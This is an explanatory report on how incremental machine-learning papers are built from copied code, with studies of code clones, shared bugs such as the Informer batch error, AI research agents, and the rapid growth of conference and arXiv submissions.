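# Incremental machine-learning papers built from copied code: causes and effects on the research literature

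## How a machine-learning paper is built from shared code, and what critics object to

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which people write programs that learn a task from examples, so that nobody has to write every rule by hand. Most current work uses neural networks, which are programs with anywhere from thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers. Researchers train a network by showing it examples and changing these numbers to correct its errors. They publish their findings as short papers, mainly at yearly conferences. A large share of these papers describe a new method, very often an old one with a part changed, and compare it with older methods on a shared test.

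An incremental paper contributes a small change to an existing method, which may or may not be sound or useful. Critics complain that the literature has filled with incremental papers whose authors take someone else's code, alter it slightly, adjust the settings until the score rises and publish the result, because degrees and jobs depend on how many papers they have. This complaint contains several accusations, which are easier to tell apart after seeing how such a paper is made.

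### One paper, from copied code to conference

This example paper is invented, but each step in making it is ordinary. A doctoral student works on image classification, the task of sorting photographs into categories such as "otter" and "tractor". In February 2026 she comes to think that a different formula would improve one module of the usual network, the part that sets how much weight each region of a picture receives.

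She doesn't need to write a network from scratch. A framework, a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, supplies ready-made parts for building and training one. She also wants a complete working program to start from, so she goes to GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and finds the repository (a project's published code) of a group that released a strong image classifier the year before. She forks it, which means she makes her own copy to change. The copy already loads the photographs, builds the network, trains it and computes its score. She replaces one file of 80 lines and leaves the other 5,000 lines unchanged.

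Next she picks a benchmark, a fixed dataset and score that researchers use to compare methods. She chooses a common one, CIFAR-100, which holds 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories. The network trains on 50,000 of them, and its score is its accuracy on the remaining 10,000, the test set. Her baseline, the existing method she compares her own against, is the unaltered network from the repository. Its makers reported 80.3% accuracy. Her first run reaches 80.1%.

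So she tunes her method, trying different settings and keeping those that score best. These settings, or hyperparameters, include the size of each correction during training and the number of passes through the photographs. Over two weeks she tries 40 combinations, and the best one reaches 80.8%, half a percentage point above the baseline.

Some or all of that half point may be luck. Every training run involves chance, for example in the network's starting numbers. A number called the random seed fixes these chance elements, and changing it changes the score a little. Suppose this network's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and neither the new module nor the tuning has any effect, so that each of the 40 runs is a random draw around an average of 80.3%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 40 will on average be about 2.16 standard deviations, or 0.54 points,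 above the mean, which is slightly more than the gain she is about to report. She could check whether the gain is real by running both networks with ten seeds each and tuning the baseline as hard as she tuned her own version.

Many authors do neither. In *Replication Issues in AI research* (2020), Denny Britz attributed this partly to the time involved, since a single large training run can take weeks. But Britz also compared a published result to a winning lottery ticket, because readers never hear about the hundred losing ones. Britz, who had previously worked in finance, noted that some hedge funds log every time a team looks at its test data and mark down the final result accordingly. Machine learning has no such log, and the student can check her score on the 10,000 test photographs as often as she likes.

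The student adds a row to a table of older methods, with her own number in bold. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (1999), a Computing Research Association memo, quotes Fred Brooks on why computing researchers need such comparisons. A new fact about nature is a contribution however small it is, but anyone can create a new program, so a researcher "must show that the creation is better". A benchmark score is a quick way to show that. But according to the memo, the link between the idea and the improvement should matter as much as the improvement's size. The student's table doesn't show how much of her improvement came from the new formula and how much came from the fortnight of tuning.

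By early May she has filled nine pages, the most that NeurIPS allows. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (formerly NIPS), is one of the field's three leading general conferences, with ICML and ICLR. The chairs may reject her paper before it goes to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists possible grounds, including altered margins, an author's name left in an anonymous manuscript, and the same work under review elsewhere. If they don't reject it, volunteer reviewers who do not know her name read and score it.

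The same week, she posts it under her own name on arXiv, a public server. It is now a preprint, a paper that anyone can read but no reviewer has yet approved. NeurIPS permits this, tells reviewers not to look for such copies, and acknowledges that authors want the date stamp in case another group has the same idea. Preprints also let authors make their work public even if a conference rejects it. Participants in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of preprinting in computing, were content to post work regardless of whether a prestigious conference's reviewers might reject it.

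If reviewers reject a student's paper because the gain is too small, she can soon submit it elsewhere. According to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, full papers were due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September. ICLR's call for papers for 2027 set a deadline of 18 September for abstracts, while she was still waiting for NeurIPS, and 25 September for full papers. After a NeurIPS rejection, she would have one day to improve the paper and change the template. ICLR decides on 16 December. If it also rejects the paper, she can submit it to ICML until 22 January 2027, the deadline Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. The same paper can thus go to three sets of reviewers in under nine months.

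### Why conferences set the rhythm

In most sciences, the student would have sent her paper to a journal whenever she finished it. Moshe Vardi, then editor of *Communications of the ACM*, computing's main professional magazine, wrote in 2009 that computing was, as far as he knew, the only scientific community to publish primarily through conferences. He repeated this a year later in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*. His 2009 letter in the magazine credited the 1999 memo with making the practice respectable with promotion committees. The memo's case rested largely on speed, since a conference paper took about seven months to appear and a journal article took one to two years. Conferences also gave authors a live audience of peers and, by the memo's count, four or five reviews per paper, compared with two or three at a journal.

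The memo conceded two weaknesses, tight page limits and little time to polish. Both matter in the student's case, because an author with nine pages and a fixed deadline is likely to drop seed checks and properly tuned baselines. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, the CRA's current guidance, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) still rank conferences equal to or above journals. They also warn evaluators that some areas of computing expect two or three papers from an entire doctorate, while students in others publish several a year.

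Machine learning has journals, and some accept papers all year. When NeurIPS (2026) announced its journal track, it offered 88 papers from three of them a place at this December's conference. For comparison, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) traced the first authors of 4,037 papers at NeurIPS 2024 in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*.

Chen and colleagues also argue that conferences have lost their old advantage of speed. They estimate that much AI research stays useful for under seven months, less than the yearly conference cycle, so authors often present work that is already out of date, and a rejected paper may no longer be new enough for the next conference. They do not measure this lag, but the student's case is consistent with their claim. If ICML accepts her paper on the third attempt, she will present it at the end of July 2027, almost fifteen months after she first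 submitted it and posted the preprint.

By then, few people first learn of a paper's results from the conference, but the conference still judges the paper's quality. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the ICLR chairs describe peer review as a way to separate signal from noise and to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. Each deadline is therefore a chance to earn a credential, and researchers who miss one wait months for the next. This makes projects that fit between two deadlines attractive.

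### Four practices under one complaint

The complaint combines legitimate code reuse, incremental work, splitting one study into several papers, and misconduct. Each calls for a different response, and reasonable people would disagree about the borderline cases of each.

The student reused code when she forked the repository. Conferences encourage reuse, and NeurIPS asks researchers whose papers are accepted to link to their code. Methods that run inside the same program are also easier to compare than methods that each group has rewritten for itself. The hard cases concern permission, as when a repository has no licence, the short legal text by which programmers grant others the right to use their code. GitHub's terms let the student fork such a repository, but copyright reserves most other uses for the people who wrote the code. Even if she credits them and nobody objects when she publishes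 her altered version, she has not strictly met the standard NeurIPS sets for reviewers who want to use code from a submission, which is that the code is public and its author has granted permission.

Her paper is incremental because it changes only 80 lines, but a small change can still work and meet a need. Suppose she applied the unaltered module to photographs of retinas, where nobody had tried it, and it detected diseased eyes more reliably than existing tools. She would have invented nothing, but Lipton and Steinhardt, two of the field's sterner critics, count applying existing methods to interesting new tasks among the sources of progress in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018).

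Thin slicing means many papers by the same people with small variations on one theme, which is roughly the definition Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues gave in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* when they tightened ICML's rules. One paper on the module with CIFAR-100 and a second with a closely related dataset would be a clear example. NeurIPS may reject both papers of such a pair if either would make the other too incremental. If the student's second paper instead contained a long mathematical analysis of why the module works, a chair could defensibly call the split slicing. A chair could also defensibly call it good editing, because nine pages will not hold both the experiments and the proofs, and the two papers would have different readers.

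Plagiarism, the presentation of other people's words, ideas or results as one's own, is misconduct whatever the size of the contribution. So is fabrication, the reporting of experiments that nobody ran. For plagiarism, NeurIPS threatens to reject all of an author's pending papers and to inform the author's university. Some cases are doubtful. A preprint with nearly the same module as the student's appears in April 2026. NeurIPS treats anything that went online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers will not reject the student's paper because of the comparison, but she must cite any paper that influenced her as prior work. Only she knows whether she read the preprint before she settled on her formula. Her 40 runs are a doubtful case of fabrication, because every figure in her table is true but she leaves out the other 39 runs.

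### How the complaint took shape

Lipton and Steinhardt trace insiders' criticism of the field's habits back to 1976, when Drew McDermott accused artificial-intelligence researchers of abandoning self-discipline. In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe observed that researchers rarely published evaluations of the systems they described. By 2009 researchers were publishing many evaluations, but Timothy Armstrong and co-authors noted that papers on search engines kept reporting gains over the same weak baselines, so a long series of these gains added up to very little.

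The modern version of this criticism dates from December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a "test of time" award at NIPS for work with Benjamin Recht. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy because it produced practical results that its practitioners could not explain. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge insulting and wrong, and argued that in the history of technology, working artefacts have almost always come before the theory.

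LeCun answered a demand for theory, but Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they mostly wanted better experiments. They had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, and they did not ask anyone to invent less. They objected that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks, or "trying things until they work". For example, practitioners adjust their networks until the standard training procedure can handle them, so a faster procedure may later give worse results on the test set. Rahimi and Recht also conceded that one example from their speech was weaker than they had presented it, after a colleague traced it to a software bug. Neither the speech nor the addendum was about copied code or the number of papers, though people who complain about those things often borrow the word "alchemy".

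Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed in July 2018 with four patterns that they believed were spreading. Authors presented speculation as explanation. They propped up weak arguments with needless mathematics, which Lipton and Steinhardt called "mathiness". For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training procedure, included a theorem whose proof later turned out to be wrong. Authors also misused language, for instance by calling a narrow prediction task "reading comprehension". Finally, they failed to identify where their gains came from, the pattern that fits the invented student. They proposed several changes at once and skipped the ablation study, which removes each change in turn to see which ones matter. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example was a re-test in which a network design from 1997, tuned with equal care, beat a series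 of newer ones. Others have since run similar re-tests in many subfields.

In their paper, they argued from selected examples rather than a sample of the literature, and they said they were only speculating when they called the patterns a trend. To spare junior researchers, they took their examples from established authors and their own work, which shows at least that the habits were not confined to beginners. They also said the community had advanced its standards "far beyond what sufficed a decade ago" in reproducibility, among other respects. Readers of their drafts raised a serious objection, that a faster and noisier flow of papers might produce more progress than a careful one. For example, the 2012 paper that set off the deep-learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary.

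In 2020, Britz wrote that open repositories encourage "a copy-and-paste SOTA chasing mentality", where SOTA stands for state of the art, the best score so far on a benchmark. In Britz's account, a researcher can copy code that nearly holds the record, change a few settings, and with some luck get a publishable result. Without the code, the same researcher might have had to think the problem through from the beginning. Britz still concluded that the benefits of open code outweigh its harms, and thought that every publication should include it.

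Recent criticism is harsher. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) link the rapid growth in publications to the acceptance of studies that are misleading, flawed or possibly fraudulent. ICLR's chairs now worry about "paper-shaped objects". The student in the story understood the 80 lines she changed, but AI systems can generate these objects for users who cannot check any of their claims.

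### The claims to test

Put together, the complaint makes four claims, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

One objection is that papers now take less time and money to produce, though this need not be bad. ICLR, in its call for papers, tells experienced researchers that they can perhaps finish in half the time what they would have submitted five years ago, and asks them to use the time saved for more ambitious work.

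Critics also claim that many papers rest on copied code. Researchers can check this by searching repositories for code clones, which are stretches of identical or nearly identical code. A high count would show that reuse is common, but not whether the papers built on it are any good.

Critics also claim that people write quick papers because their degrees, jobs, grants or visas depend on how many they publish. This is harder to establish. A field that gains researchers and better tools every year will produce more papers even without that pressure, so a rising total is weak evidence of motive.

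The last claim is that publication has become a weaker signal of whether a paper's claims are correct and whether they matter. ICLR's chairs treat correctness and significance as separate questions for a reviewer, and the literature could get worse on either. Large numbers of correct but trivial papers waste readers' time. If many of the reported gains are like the student's half point, readers also come to believe false things.

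## Studies of research code: how much is copied and how much work it saves

The invented student wrote 80 lines of code and copied 5,000 from someone else. With a similar idea in 2007, she would have written nearly the whole program herself, after doing a lot of calculus on paper.

### What a student had to write, from 2007 to 2026

A small network that sorts pictures into categories can multiply a picture's numbers, x, by a table of weights, W₁, and squeeze each result into the range from 0 to 1 with a function σ, which gives h = σ(W₁x). It then multiplies h by another table, W₂, and converts the results into probabilities p, one for each category. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, L = −log p_c, where c is the correct category. This requires the gradient, which is how fast L changes as each weight changes. In 2007 a student whose group had no library of its own worked out the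 gradient by hand. The error at the output is e = p − y, where y is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The gradient for W₂ is e hᵀ. The gradient for W₁ is [(W₂ᵀe) ⊙ h ⊙ (1 − h)] xᵀ, where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

She then typed these formulas into MATLAB or C++ and wrote more code to load the pictures, adjust the weights and compute the score. If she put a new module in the middle of the network, she had to derive gradients for it. Mistakes were hard to notice because a network with a slightly wrong gradient often still learns, but less well. Careful students checked each formula by moving one weight w up and down by a tiny amount ε and comparing their gradient with (L(w + ε) − L(w − ε)) / 2ε.

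Automatic differentiation made this work unnecessary. The framework stores a derivative rule for every basic operation and chains the rules together. Suppose the loss is (wx − y)², with w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5. The framework computes wx = 6, then 6 − 5 = 1, then 1² = 1, and keeps the intermediate values. Working backwards, it finds that the derivative of the square is 2 × 1 = 2, that of the subtraction is 1, and that of the product with respect to w is x = 2. It multiplies these to get the gradient, 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. A student can now compute millions of such gradients with one line of code.

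Theano, from the University of Montreal, brought this method to many deep-learning researchers. In *Unraveling Code Clone Dynamics in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2024), Assi, Hassan and Zou date the first recorded change in Aesara, a project that continues Theano's code, to January 2008. Theano users wrote each layer of a network as a formula and also wrote the loop that trains it. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, the year Keras appeared, and Facebook's researchers began PyTorch in 2016. Keras and PyTorch supplied the common layers ready-made, so a student could define a standard network in a few dozen lines.

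Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that the gradient code in a typical conference paper now comes from large, well-tested frameworks. They expect most bugs to be in the code that prepares the data.

From late 2018, the company Hugging Face offered networks that other people had already trained. A student could load one by name and adapt it to her own task with a short script, without having to design a network or pay for the long first stage of training.

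Since 2024, AI agents, which write code, run it and act on the results, have taken over much of the remaining work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes several. The AI Scientist generates an idea, codes and runs the experiment, draws the figures and drafts the paper for under $15. AutoResearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, alters a training program and tests the changes overnight. A student using such a tool writes a question and some instructions, then reads the results in the morning.

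### Clones inside software projects

This history shows that people type less code than they used to, but not how much of the remaining code they copy. Software engineers study this by counting code clones. In *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021), Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues collected 79 open-source deep-learning projects from GitHub, 59 of them in Python, and an equal number of ordinary projects in the same languages. They searched each project for clones with NiCad, a program that compares blocks of at least five lines.

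NiCad finds exact copies, copies in which only the names have changed, and copies in which up to 30% of the code differs. Jebnoun and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes a neuron's output by either of two formulas. NiCad can detect a copy of this function that is unchanged, has a renamed input, or has two extra lines for another formula. It does not count a newly written function that gives the same answers by looking up the formula in a table.

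On average, clones made up about 27% of the code in the deep-learning projects, while earlier studies of ordinary software had found between 7% and 23%. In a direct comparison, the Python deep-learning projects had a clearly higher share of clones than the ordinary Python projects. The difference was not statistically significant for Java or C#, but the comparison included only 6 Java projects and 14 C# projects of each kind.

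The clones in deep-learning code were also more scattered. In the Python projects, 46% of cloned lines matched other lines in the same file, compared with 55% in ordinary software. Jebnoun and colleagues then read the clones in six projects by hand. More than a third of those that concerned deep learning were in code that constructs a model, and most of these set its parameters or hyperparameters. In one example, two functions that configure a small and a large version of an image classifier differ only in some of their numbers. One would expect such clones from people who try many variants of a design that already works.

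It is unclear how strongly cloned code is linked to bugs. About 76% of the bug fixes in the Python deep-learning projects changed cloned code, far more than the clones' share of the code. But the study counted a whole set of changes as clone-related when altered lines fell inside a clone, so large fixes were more likely to qualify. Only about 2% of the cloned fragments had a recorded bug, and bugs in clones did not take significantly longer to fix. Copying can still multiply the work of a fix. In Keras, seven optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights) had the same set-up code, so a developer who wanted to correct the data type of one counter had to make the correction seven times.

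Assi and colleagues ran NiCad on successive versions of nine frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, and followed each pair of cloned functions through the project's history. In some frameworks the amount of cloned code fell as developers merged duplicates, switched to outside libraries or removed features. In all nine, more than half of the bugs the researchers counted involved large clones.

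They also used another tool to look for files shared between frameworks, and counted two files as clones when at least 60% of their contents matched. Apart from the period when TensorFlow absorbed Keras, they found only 20 such pairs in seven years. In one pair, the developers of Ray, a system for spreading work over many computers, had adapted a training example from a TensorFlow tutorial. No pair remained clones for more than two years, and files that defined network designs did so for six months at most.

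Neither study measures copying between papers. On the invented student's repository, NiCad would compare her 5,080 lines only with one another. It might find a few blocks that the original group had duplicated, but it would not detect that she took 5,000 lines from that group, because the originals are in another repository. Comparing the two repositories would show that about 98% of her code is copied. A reader could not judge from either result whether her 80 lines contain a good idea. If she had loaded the network from a library instead of copying it, she would have relied just as heavily on other people's work and left no clones.

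The samples also differ from research code. Jebnoun and colleagues filtered out projects with few releases, and many papers' repositories have only one.

### Copying from one paper to the next

Forks are the easiest form of code reuse to count because GitHub records them. In *Towards a Change Taxonomy for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues (2022) used 2019 data on 1,346 repositories that cited arXiv papers. Other users had forked these repositories 67,369 times, or about 50 times each, but only 9% of the forks, four or five per repository, contained any changes. The owners of 42% of the altered forks offered changes back to the original project, which accepted about half of them. In a sample of the changes that fork owners did not offer back, the researchers mostly found tuned parameters, new data and features for a particular application.

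An author of an incremental paper would make these changes, but so would a company adapting the code for its own product, and Bhatia and colleagues did not set out to link forks to later papers. A low share of altered forks is also compatible with a lot of copying, because anyone can download a repository and upload an altered version under a new name, which GitHub does not record as a fork.

*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) comes closer to measuring borrowing between papers. The researchers collected 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. They used a language model to check whether each paper's repository credited earlier ones, which they treat as a sign of borrowed or adapted code. By their counts, about 30 repositories credited another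 for every 100 papers with public training or test code in 2021, and about 40 did in each year from 2023 to 2025. The most-credited fifth of repositories received 81.5% of all credits.

This measure can overcount copying if authors credit a project only out of courtesy, and undercount it if they copy without credit. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the language model until its answers matched human judgements on 100 papers, but they lacked the resources to estimate its error rate on the rest.

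Their figures also leave out papers without public code, which were more than half of those accepted in 2025. They report a marked fall in code sharing that year at all five conferences, but by their own counts the share of papers with training or test code rose slightly at ICML from 2024 to 2025. At ICCV it fell from 48% to 41% between 2023 and 2025.

No study appears to have measured copying directly by comparing thousands of papers' repositories and tracing blocks of code from one to the next. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) describes the sequence such a study would need to trace, from an original research prototype to other people's replications and then to users' forks, but it leaves out the forks because its subject is defects. The tool that Assi and colleagues used across frameworks was built for large comparisons of this kind, though it would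 miss older copying if papers' code diverges as quickly as the frameworks' code did. The existing evidence supports the claim that many papers build on other people's repositories, but it does not show how much of a typical paper's code is copied or whether that share is growing.

### The condition of the code that people copy

In 2019, Zhang's *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* examined more than 1,700 repositories and found that many were poorly written, badly documented and hard to set up. Wolter and Veeramacheneni later checked which standard files researchers include with their code. They followed the GitHub links in accepted ICML papers from 2014 to 2024 and in 2024 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, which gave them 3,474 repositories for 2024 alone.

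Of the 2024 ICML repositories, 95% had a README, a file that introduces the project. Only about half had a licence, a share that had barely changed in a decade. About 39% had one of the two usual files that list the other software a program needs. Roughly a quarter were packaged, so other researchers could install the code as a library instead of copying it. Automated tests, which check whether the code still does what its author intended, were rare at all three conferences.

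These counts are an imperfect guide to quality. The crawl recorded whether certain files and folders existed, so a README counted even if it gave no steps for reproducing the results. It also captured the repositories as they were in 2025, and some authors may have tidied or neglected theirs since publication.

Wolter and Veeramacheneni also give the arguments against stricter standards. Tests of neural networks are expensive, often have no single correct answer to check against, and take time from groups that are racing one another to publish. They accept that skipping tests saves time on a small, short project, but argue that it loses more time over several years, because researchers usually build each project on their last one. Copying adds to the lost time because each owner of a copy has to fix a bug separately, whereas users of a packaged library can install the corrected version.

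### Shared code and shared errors

Shared code makes comparisons fairer because the methods use the same data, scoring rule and usually training procedure. It also saves other researchers from guessing at what a paper leaves out. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a test by Edward Raff, who tried to re-implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%.

Anyone who builds on a program also inherits its faults. *Informer* (2020) introduced a network for forecasting long series of measurements, and its code became a common starting point for other forecasting papers. *SparseTSF* (2024) describes a bug that had been in this codebase since *Informer* and that Qiu and colleagues exposed in 2024.

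To save time, a program tests a network on batches of many examples at once, say 32 or 512. If the number of test examples is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and the bug made the code discard it. If a test has 2,700 examples, the program drops 12 of them with batches of 32, but 140, or about 5% of the test, with batches of 512. The score thus depended on a setting that should only have affected speed.

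According to *SparseTSF*, large batches made results look significantly better on two common benchmarks, ETTh1 and ETTh2, but had little effect on the others. The Informer experiments used batches of 32, so the fault could have removed at most 31 examples from any test. It became serious when later researchers kept the code and raised the batch size. It also undermined the main advantage of sharing code, because methods run with different batch sizes were tested on slightly different examples.

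Researchers then had to repair the comparisons one paper at a time. *SparseTSF* took its baseline results from another group, which had fixed the bug and rerun the older methods, and its own method still did well. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) also turned the faulty setting off. *K²VAE* (2025) and *LightGTS* (2025) still had to explain, in the same sentences, that they had turned it off for all their baselines. None of these papers estimates how many published results the bug had distorted.

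The case also counts in favour of shared code. Outsiders could find the fault because the program was public. If each group had written its own private version, some would have made similar mistakes that nobody could have found.

A bug can also make a method look worse than it is. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) re-tests a published model that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action. The released evaluation code gave the model the action from one step earlier, which raised its one-step prediction error by 55% (uncertainty range 26% to 93%). There is no sign that this bug has spread, but anyone who used the code to compare a new method with this model would have had an unfairly weak baseline and could have reported an improvement that came entirely from the bug.

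### Agents that write the experiments

Feng and Liu use "vibe researching" to mean that a person supplies the question and the judgement while AI agents search the literature, write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. They offer a perspective on where research is heading, and support most of their claims about its effects with arguments rather than measurements.

Feng and Liu expect benefits for researchers with few resources. A professor with no doctoral students could test an idea that used to require a team, and people could spend an afternoon on side questions that didn't justify a semester of work. But they think the same saving in effort would encourage weak papers, because many people might spend a weekend on a dull idea that few would spend six months on. They worry less about obviously bad papers, which reviewers can reject, than about correct but unexciting variations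 on known methods. Agents also write fluently, so a thin study could look as careful as a thorough one.

Much of their case depends on how much effort checking takes. They argue that reviewing a 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and that people close to a deadline will skim. The forecasting bug partly supports this, since it remained in a widely used program for more than three years. But it also shows that researchers were failing to check borrowed code long before agents wrote any of it. Feng and Liu suggest that software could do part of the checking, for example by flagging impossible statistics or comparing a program with its specification. If such checks become easy and reliable, their argument will be much weaker.

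Their worry about training is harder to address with better tools. A student who rebuilds a baseline from scratch learns how it can go wrong, and she needs that knowledge to supervise an agent. They propose that supervisors let students delegate a task only after the students have done it by hand. A student would write one baseline and explain its weaknesses before handing such work to an agent.

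Most of the available measurements come from related kinds of work. Feng and Liu cite a controlled experiment in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. In a study of customer-support staff, AI raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices. For research itself, Feng and Liu cite an evaluation in which many of The AI Scientist's experiments failed because of coding errors, and they report that an ICLR workshop accepted a paper produced by its successor. The evaluation tested an early system, and agents have become much better at programming since. Feng and Liu list the lack of direct evidence as an open problem. They propose a trial in which people do the same research tasks with different amounts of AI help, and judges score the results for quality and novelty without knowing how much help each person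 had.

Agents may also make copying harder to measure. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe Paper2Code, a 2025 system that writes a program from a paper's text alone and reproduced about 45% of the results in one benchmark. Its output can do the same job as the original program without sharing a line with it. NiCad would not count that output as a clone, so a future survey could show less copied code even if researchers relied on earlier papers as much as before.

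## Counts of papers and of the people who submit them

AI tools may make copied code harder to detect, but if they also make papers easier to produce, people should be submitting more of them. Nearly all the totals that conferences and preprint servers publish have risen steeply.

NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. ICLR submissions rose 68% in a single year, according to its fact sheet for 2026. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, puts ICML 2026 at over 24,000 papers, and AAAI, a conference on all of artificial intelligence, drew about 29,000 for its 2026 meeting. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several conferences on the computer processing of language in cycles of a few months, saw its total rise by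 62% between two cycles of the same year (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026). Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives three monthly totals for arXiv, which include physics, mathematics and other sciences besides computing.

| Venue | Period | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2020 | 9,467 | |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 (24.5%) |
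| ICLR | 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 (32%) |
| ICLR | 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 (27%) |
| ICML | 2026 | over 24,000 | |
| AAAI | 2026 | about 29,000 | |
| ACL Rolling Review | January 2026 | 10,518 | |
| ACL Rolling Review | May 2026 | 17,087 | |
| arXiv, all subjects | September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| arXiv, all subjects | September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| arXiv, all subjects | September 2026 | 40,363 | |

arXiv's monthly total took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. That is growth of about 10% a year up to 2024 and 40% a year since. Much of the second doubling may have happened within 2026, because Physics Today put the average at roughly 24,000 a month around the start of the year. September 2026 set a record, though, so comparing it with an average exaggerates the jump a little.

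Machine learning probably grew faster than arXiv as a whole, but one widely read figure looks wrong. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, wrote that computer science submissions had sextupled in two years. If they had, and every other subject had stayed level, computer science would have made up less than a fifth of arXiv's submissions in 2024, when it was already the largest subject. The biologist Avasthi (2026) reports the sixfold rise for cs.AI, arXiv's narrower category for artificial intelligence, which is far more plausible. Authors choose their own categories, so some of that rise may come from papers they would once have filed elsewhere.

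### The figure for ICLR 2027

In October 2026, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) posted that ICLR 2027 had received a much larger number of submissions, 60,000. The post included a screenshot of a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou with the figure 55,972. Both numbers are unofficial, and the post does not specify whether they cover abstracts or complete papers.

The number of registered abstracts could be much higher than the number of submitted papers, because registering an abstract takes only a few minutes. Anyone still waiting for a NeurIPS decision when ICLR's abstracts were due had a reason to register one in case of rejection. Many of them would then have had no paper to submit to ICLR because NeurIPS had accepted theirs. ICLR's official count of 19,525 for 2026 includes only valid papers in the right format.

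If 55,972 is a count of abstracts and a third of them were never followed by a full paper, about 37,000 papers would remain, still nearly twice the 2026 total. ICLR therefore probably grew very fast, but the circulating figures are not enough to show that it tripled.

### Who sends the papers

The ICLR chairs have published the most detailed figures on submitters. They compared the author lists of the 2026 submissions with the final list of program committee members, who review the papers. About 20% of submissions, or some 3,900, had no author on that list, and ICLR calls these "no-reviewer" papers. About 15% of them had a single author, and about 40% had authors who submitted more than one such paper.

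The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of the papers with no committee member among their authors and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other submissions. They say that many papers in this group clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated material and that many others were excellent. If authors withdrew papers in this group as often as other submissions, these rates imply that the group made up roughly 450 of the 5,355 accepted papers.

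The 20% is only a rough measure of inexperience, because an experienced researcher who did not serve in 2026 counts as absent. The desk-rejection rate also doesn't fit the chairs' other numbers. A quarter of 3,900 is about 975, but ICLR's retrospective on the same conference gives 779 desk rejections in total. The chairs may have calculated the quarter from a larger pool that included submissions they later ruled invalid.

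Even so, the 20% limits how much of the growth newcomers can explain. ICLR gained 7,922 submissions between 2025 and 2026. Even if every 2025 submission had come from a group with at least one committee member, which is unlikely, the 3,900 no-reviewer papers in 2026 would account for just under half of that gain. The rest would have come from groups with a committee member. The chairs believe that newcomers' papers make up much of the recent rise across the field, which could be true even if established groups contribute as much or more.

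The newcomers' share was larger at ACL Rolling Review, where the *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that about 6,500 papers, 38% of the May submissions, came from authors with no available publication record. Some of these people may have publications that the service could not see. Most of them sent only one paper, so a limit on papers per person would not have stopped them. Between January and May, the number of reviewers rose by 23%, while the number of area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers, rose from 1,415 to 1,424. Each area chair had about 12 papers to handle in May, compared with 7 in January.

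Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault about a different group, the relatively small share of authors who send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. arXiv also reports more thin slicing, or "salami papers". At ICLR 2026, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers, and many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the average. The chairs also found authors who submitted several nearly identical versions of one paper. ICLR (2025) noted that language models make this easier, though people can do it without them.

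The complaint about thin slicing, or splitting one piece of work into several papers, applies more to these repeat submitters than to the newcomers at ACL Rolling Review, who mostly submitted one paper each. A newcomer's single paper may still be weak, copied or generated by AI. This difference matters for conference policy because caps on papers per author, which arXiv and several conferences introduced this year, mainly restrain the repeat submitters.

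Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, has seen an extreme version of both trends. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the journal's announcements, reports that submissions tripled within a year. Single-author submissions rose to 13 times their earlier number, so their share of the total more than quadrupled. One person submitted five papers in a day. The editors desk-rejected about 6% of submissions in 2023 and now desk-reject about 53%. One editor interviewed a few of the authors concerned, and some could not explain their own papers.

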